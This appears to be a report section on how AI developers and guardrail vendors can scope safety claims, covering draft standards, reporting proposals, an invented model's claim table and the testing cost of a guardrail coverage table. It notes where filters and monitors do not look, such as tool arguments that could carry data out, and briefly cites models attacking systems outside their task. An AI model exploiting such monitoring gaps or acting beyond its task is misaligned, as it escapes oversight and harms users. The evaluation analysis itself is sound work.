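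### Work on an official AI scheme

No official Common Criteria protection profile for AI models or chat services appears to exist as of early December 2026. The certification community is still debating the approach. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), a session at the community's autumn conference, ICCC, asked whether it still makes sense to certify products the same way as before.

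The closest official work is ISO/IEC 26160, which began in February 2026 according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*. According to ISO, it will add AI-specific notes to Common Criteria's assurance requirements and evaluator tasks, and it also considers a new class of functional requirements for AI. A working group has prepared a draft. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes another project, ISO/IEC 25959, which would measure how capable an attacker must be to carry out particular attacks on deep-learning systems, including language models. This could supply the scale that assurance levels lack. At present, if one developer reports that its system withstood 200 attempts and another reports 74 hours of expert attack, a buyer can't tell which result is stronger.

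ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) outlines a modular profile for machine-learning systems. The profile is the speakers' own proposal, and no authority has adopted it. They would use conventional penetration testing to check the protection of AI-specific assets, rather than concentrate on attacks that exploit the model itself. A chatbot with well-protected weights and training data could therefore pass and still give a teenager dangerous advice.

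European standards bodies are also concentrating on cybersecurity. ETSI has published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft for high-risk AI systems, was open for public comment until July 14, and CEN lists January 12, 2027 as the publication date for the final version. The standard will cover attacks such as inputs designed to make a model fail, but developers won't be able to use it to get outside confirmation of a refusal rate.

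## What should a properly scoped safety claim contain?

There is no official scheme, so a developer that wants to publish a well-scoped claim has to work from unofficial proposals. None of them covers everything a buyer needs, but together they cover most of it.

### What the existing proposals add

The most detailed proposal covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out 28 reporting criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under these criteria, a developer must identify the exact version it tested, say whether customers get the same one, list the safeguards that were active, and give a margin of error and the number of runs. It must also report results under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it didn't test any.

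Under STREAM, a report gets credit only for information in the same document as the result, so a condition that the developer disclosed elsewhere doesn't count. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they share them with an independent body and include its statement in the report. Both rules would suit other kinds of safety claim. But STREAM's criteria cover only the reporting, so a clear report of a badly designed test can get full marks. None of them covers surfaces or endpoints. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to find out which criteria are hard to meet.

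Gringras puts the deployment path at the centre. The Scaffold Safety Scorecard, proposed for use in model cards, is a table of safety rates with one row for each property and one column for each configuration. It deliberately has no overall score. For each configuration it adds the "number needed to harm":

NNH = 1 / |*p*₁ − *p*₂|

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the safety rates on the two paths. For Fable 5.1, with rates of 94.67% through the API and 99.53% in claude.ai, the NNH is about 21, which means about one extra failure for every 21 harmful requests sent through the API instead of the app. This is easier to grasp than a difference in percentages, but the formula ignores which path is safer and how common failures were to begin with. The two rates should therefore appear beside it.

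The scorecard also has a "methodology stamp" recording, for example, whether the researchers registered their plan in advance and cross-checked the grading. The stamp can't guarantee that the reported number is correct. In a side test of agent software, Gringras found that a scoring program had mistaken the pronoun "I" in long answers for a multiple-choice option, which inflated the gap between two products from 15 points to 48. Reading the raw answers revealed the error after rerunning the analysis under different assumptions had missed it.

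*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores claims that companies have already published, using eight weighted categories worth 100 points in total. It also rates confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, based on how far outsiders can inspect the evidence. In the worked example, OpenAI's promise to publish safety results for major releases gets 61 points and medium confidence. Keeping the confidence rating separate from the score is sensible, because a carefully worded claim may depend on evidence that nobody outside the company can see.

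The weights work less well for scope, though. "Claim object and scope" is worth only 10 points, so a statement could in theory score 90 even if readers couldn't tell which product it described. Samadi warns against using the categories as a checklist, and a careful auditor would probably mark such a statement down in other categories too. It would be simpler to refuse to score a claim until its object is clear.

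Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to automatically generate a machine-readable system card with each release. The card would list the versions of the model and guardrails, the filter thresholds and any changes to the system prompt. Each known hazard would get an identifier. A company could then automatically block a release if, say, it contained an older guardrail than the previous release did.

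Their example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. The developer changes a guardrail and the system prompt, and version 1.3 of the card records both changes under the hazard's identifier. The entry for version 1.2 is less satisfactory. In it, the developer reports adjusting model parameters to make the chatbot faster, without affecting any safety components. But if the adjustment changed the chatbot's answers, a refusal rate measured on version 1.0 may no longer hold, so the entry should record whether anyone reran the tests.

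Two proposals would make descriptions of the tested system more exact. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would make authors choose among five descriptions, including a training checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version of the model), a version with relaxed refusals and the production configuration. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends naming both the model and its harness, or scaffold. It cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell more than 100-fold with a production harness and system prompt. That figure comes from one evaluation, but it shows that a reader may learn little from the model's name alone.

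### Data-retention terms already name the endpoint

AI companies already publish exact scope statements about how long they keep customers' data. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of early December 2026, lists API features with their endpoints and marks each "Yes", "Yes (qualified)" or "No" for zero data retention. It also names excluded products and models, and refers Amazon Bedrock customers to Amazon's terms.

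The table even distinguishes between versions of a tool. Web search is eligible for zero retention, but versions from February 2026 onwards run code to filter the results, so they aren't eligible unless the customer changes a setting. Anthropic also warns customers with health data that a successful request doesn't prove that their agreement covers the feature. A safety claim could include the same warning, since an unfiltered request also succeeds.

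OpenAI publishes a similar table of its own endpoints. Retention is easier to document than safety because engineers know what they designed an endpoint to store, whereas refusal rates have to be tested. Engineers also know which filters they attached to each endpoint, so a developer could publish that list now, before measuring how well the filters work.

A claim about monitoring needs to state the data retention setting. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), safety systems compatible with zero retention have judged each interaction separately, and the company was previewing one that works across several interactions.

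### The fields of a claim

A developer might want to advertise that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests". The table lists the fields this claim needs, with example values for an invented model, Larch 3.

| Field | What to state | Entry for Larch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The model's full version name, and whether customers get that version | larch-3-2026-09-14, as released |
| Surfaces and endpoints | Every path tested, including who hosts it | The developer's own API, chat endpoint |
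| Modalities | Inputs and outputs separately | Text in, text out |
| Languages | Each language and its share of the test | English and Spanish, 1,000 requests each |
| System prompt and settings | The prompt or its version, plus reasoning, tools and data retention | No system prompt or tools; reasoning on; standard retention |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | Model's training only; all filters off |
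| Threat tested | Who is asking, and how hard they try | Someone who asks once, without a jailbreak |
| Result | The score, its margin of error and the treatment of unusable answers | 1,980 of 2,000 refused, or 99.0% (95% interval 98.5% to 99.4%); unusable answers count as failures |
| Test version and date | The name and version of the test, and when it ran | Larch Harm Set 4, September 21–23, 2026 |
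| Paths excluded or untested | Paths the claim leaves out, and whether anyone tested them | Untested: phone app, images, voice, long conversations, other languages. Excluded: other companies' clouds |
| Events that void the claim | Changes or discoveries after which nobody should quote it | New weights, a changed default setting, a serious error in the test, or March 23, 2027 |

How a study treats unusable answers can change its result by several points. In Gringras's multiple-choice tests, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 14.7 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when the analysis left them out. Papers omit the evaluation date more often. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers on language-model evaluation, only 18.4% of which gave an explicit one.

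The developer has to choose voiding events that could affect the property being claimed. Changing the API's default reasoning setting might affect a refusal rate, but changing the phone app's colours doesn't. For a service that changes every week, the developer can set a limit in advance and withdraw the claim if an automatic retest falls outside it. A discovery can also void a claim, even if the product hasn't changed. If the developer learns that the test questions leaked into Larch's training data, the 99% is no longer good evidence about new requests. A newly discovered jailbreak would be a reason to warn customers, but it wouldn't void this claim, which covers only people who ask once without a jailbreak.

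The developer also has to look below the average. Suppose Larch refused 996 of the English requests and 984 of the Spanish ones. Failures were then four times as common in Spanish, and 99% describes neither language well. A better public statement would be:

> In September 2026, Larch 3 refused 99.6% of 1,000 harmful requests in English and 98.4% of 1,000 in Spanish. We sent each request once, as text, through our own API, with no system prompt and our filters off. We haven't tested our phone app, images, voice, longer conversations or other languages. These results don't cover Larch 3 on other companies' clouds.

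The complete table, with the margins of error for each language, can go directly underneath.

### Rules for headlines

A headline has room for only one or two conditions. For Larch, it could be "Larch 3 refused at least 98% of harmful text requests in our English and Spanish API tests". Five rules lead to that wording:

1. Use the past tense for a test result. "Refused" reports what happened, whereas "refuses" also predicts what untested paths and later versions will do.
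2. Include any condition whose absence would make the product look safer than the evidence shows. "Text" and "API" belong in Larch's headline because buyers might otherwise include images or the phone app. The fact that the filters were off can go below, since leaving it out probably makes the product look weaker.
3. If the headline covers several paths or languages, give the lowest result or the range. Don't use "up to" with the best one.
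4. Keep "all", "every" and "any" for claims with evidence on every path they include.
5. Put the remaining conditions on the same page, where a reader will see them before relying on the number.

A company that follows these rules will lose some sales if its competitors ignore them. A buyer can reduce that disadvantage by asking every bidder to fill in the same fields.

### Extending a result to an untested path

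If the developer wants to quote the Larch result for its phone app, it can either retest the app or show that the safeguards relevant to the claim are the same there. Using the same model isn't enough. To show that the safeguards match, whoever extends the claim has to compare everything that could affect the property, including the system prompt, reasoning setting, tools, filter thresholds, the content each filter reads and any fallback model.

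If the developer runs the same software with the same settings in a second data centre, it can reasonably extend the API result to that site after a short test for installation mistakes. If the phone app adds a system prompt and remembers earlier conversations, the app needs a new test, because the API result doesn't show whether those additions make Larch safer.

What is relevant depends on the claim. Moving a customer to zero data retention shouldn't change Larch's refusal rate, which the developer measured on single requests without monitoring. But the move could easily undermine a claim that the developer detects people who spread a dangerous request over several days.

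### A coverage table for an invented guardrail

A guardrail vendor's claim needs the same fields and must also state what the filter reads. The table below is for an invented guardrail, Sluice 2.4, running on the vendor's own servers with all thresholds set to medium.

| Content | English | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's typed message | Tested | Tested | Supported but untested |
| Text in an uploaded image | Tested | Supported but untested | Not covered |
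| Web page or file returned by a tool | Tested | Supported but untested | Supported but untested |
| Arguments sent to a tool | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Finished answer | Tested | Tested | Supported but untested |
| Streamed answer | Supported but untested | Supported but untested | Supported but untested |

"Tested" means the vendor has published a dated result for that cell, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate from the same settings. "Supported but untested" means the filter reads the content but the vendor hasn't published a result. "Not covered" means the filter never reads the content, or the vendor doesn't support that language there.

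Six of the 18 cells are tested, eight are supported but untested, and four are not covered. These counts don't measure safety, because one customer's traffic might be nearly all typed English and another's nearly all tool arguments. But a customer can look up its own paths in the table. A shop whose agent reads English web pages has evidence that Sluice checks them. It also knows that Sluice doesn't check tool arguments, which could carry a customer list out, so the vendor couldn't honestly advertise Sluice to the shop as protection for everything its agent does.

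The table also shows when an apparently harmless change leaves a customer with a configuration the evidence doesn't cover. If a customer turns on streaming to make an English chatbot feel faster, the chatbot moves from a tested cell to an untested one. The vendor could make this harder to miss by showing the cell's status next to the streaming setting.

### What full testing would cost

Suppose the vendor wants to claim that Sluice misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful items in a given cell. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

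(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An upper bound of 0.1% requires an *n* of about 3,000 per cell, so eighteen cells would need 54,000 tests. That is slightly fewer than the 60,112 evaluations in Gringras's main scaffolding study, so it is feasible when software does the grading. A person spending two minutes on each answer would need 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The vendor would also need harmless items to measure false alarms.

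The tests have to be independent of each other and resemble the requests the claim covers. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests provides much less information than testing 3,000 different requests. Testing only polite, direct requests would not show how the filter handles a determined attacker, no matter how many were tested.

Even a very good filter would probably fail at least once across the 18 cells. One that misses 1 in 10,000 items has a 74% chance of no failures in a given cell but less than a 1% chance of none in all 18, so the vendor should plan for failures. A cell with one failure needs about 4,750 tests to keep the upper bound at 0.1%, and the vendor has to fix that number in advance instead of testing until the result looks good. A weaker filter needs an ordinary margin of error, and measuring a miss rate of around 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 tests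 per cell.

The vendor can save a lot of work if it is willing to make assumptions. The estimates below assume no failures.

| Approach | Tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 18 cells in full | 54,000 | Tests are independent and realistic |
| Skip the four cells that aren't covered | 42,000 | The vendor makes no claim about them |
| Group the other 14 cells into inputs, tool results and answers | 9,000 | Cells within a group fail at similar rates |
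| Test the weakest cell in full and run 300 tests in each of the other 13 | 6,900 | The vendor has found the weakest cell, and no other cell has its own way of failing |

Grouping gives a good bound on the group's average failure rate but a weak one on each cell's rate. If the vendor divides 3,000 tests equally among the six answer cells, each gets 500, and no failures in 500 tests only rules out a failure rate above about 0.6%. Turkish streamed answers could fail several times as often as the group's average without the vendor noticing. Grouping is especially risky when paths may change in opposite directions, as they did for two models in the scaffolding study.

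Testing the weakest path first works best when the other paths only add safeguards that block content. It works less well across languages or kinds of content, because someone first has to know which is weakest. The 300 tests in each remaining cell check that guess. If a cell's failure rate were 1%, they would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time, but they wouldn't establish the 0.1% claim on their own. If the vendor infers the 0.1% claim from the weakest path's result, the remaining cells should stay "supported but untested" for that claim, with a note naming the result.

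A vendor can also accept less precision. An upper bound of 1% needs only 300 tests per cell, or 5,400 for all 18. That may be enough for a filter that catches insults, but it probably isn't for one meant to stop instructions for making a pathogen, and the vendor should prioritize testing the pathogen filter.

### Who is responsible for which part

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators fill in the parts of a report they know best. A safety claim about a finished product needs the same division of work, because usually no single company knows the whole deployment path.

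The developer should fill in the fields for the model and for every surface it runs itself. It should tell customers which safeguards operate on each endpoint and notify them before a change invalidates a published claim. If it names another company's cloud in a safety claim, it has to test that path or show that the relevant safeguards match. Otherwise, it should list the cloud as untested.

The guardrail vendor must give customers a coverage table and clearly tell them when the filter hasn't run. It must also announce updates to the models behind the filter, because these can change the detection rate even when the customer's settings stay the same. A cloud company that sells both models and filters has these duties for its filters, and should also disclose any changes it makes to a developer's model.

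The deploying company has to test the assembled product, because good results for the parts aren't enough. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed language-model systems, explains that a router, the program that chooses which model handles each request, can predict users' preferences accurately and still send the most dangerous cases to the cheapest model. It proposes that companies report what they automated, what they passed to a person, what changed after updates and where the dangerous failures occurred.

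A deploying company can also take on duties by changing a setting. OpenAI makes API customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies if they enable zero data retention or a related option that limits its abuse-monitoring logs. A hospital may have good privacy reasons to enable one of these options, but it then needs someone to ensure compliance. Its contracts should name that person or company, and its public claims shouldn't imply that OpenAI still monitors for patterns of abuse that it can no longer detect.

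The maker of the budgeting app probably can't afford 3,000 tests. It could still write 100 varied conversations in which users mention debt and despair, run them through the finished app, and have someone qualified read the replies. Finding no bad replies in 100 would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%, but the test would cover the app's own prompt, which the supplier has never seen. The company could then state that it tested 100 such conversations in English, and give the date, without presenting the supplier's 99% figure as its own.
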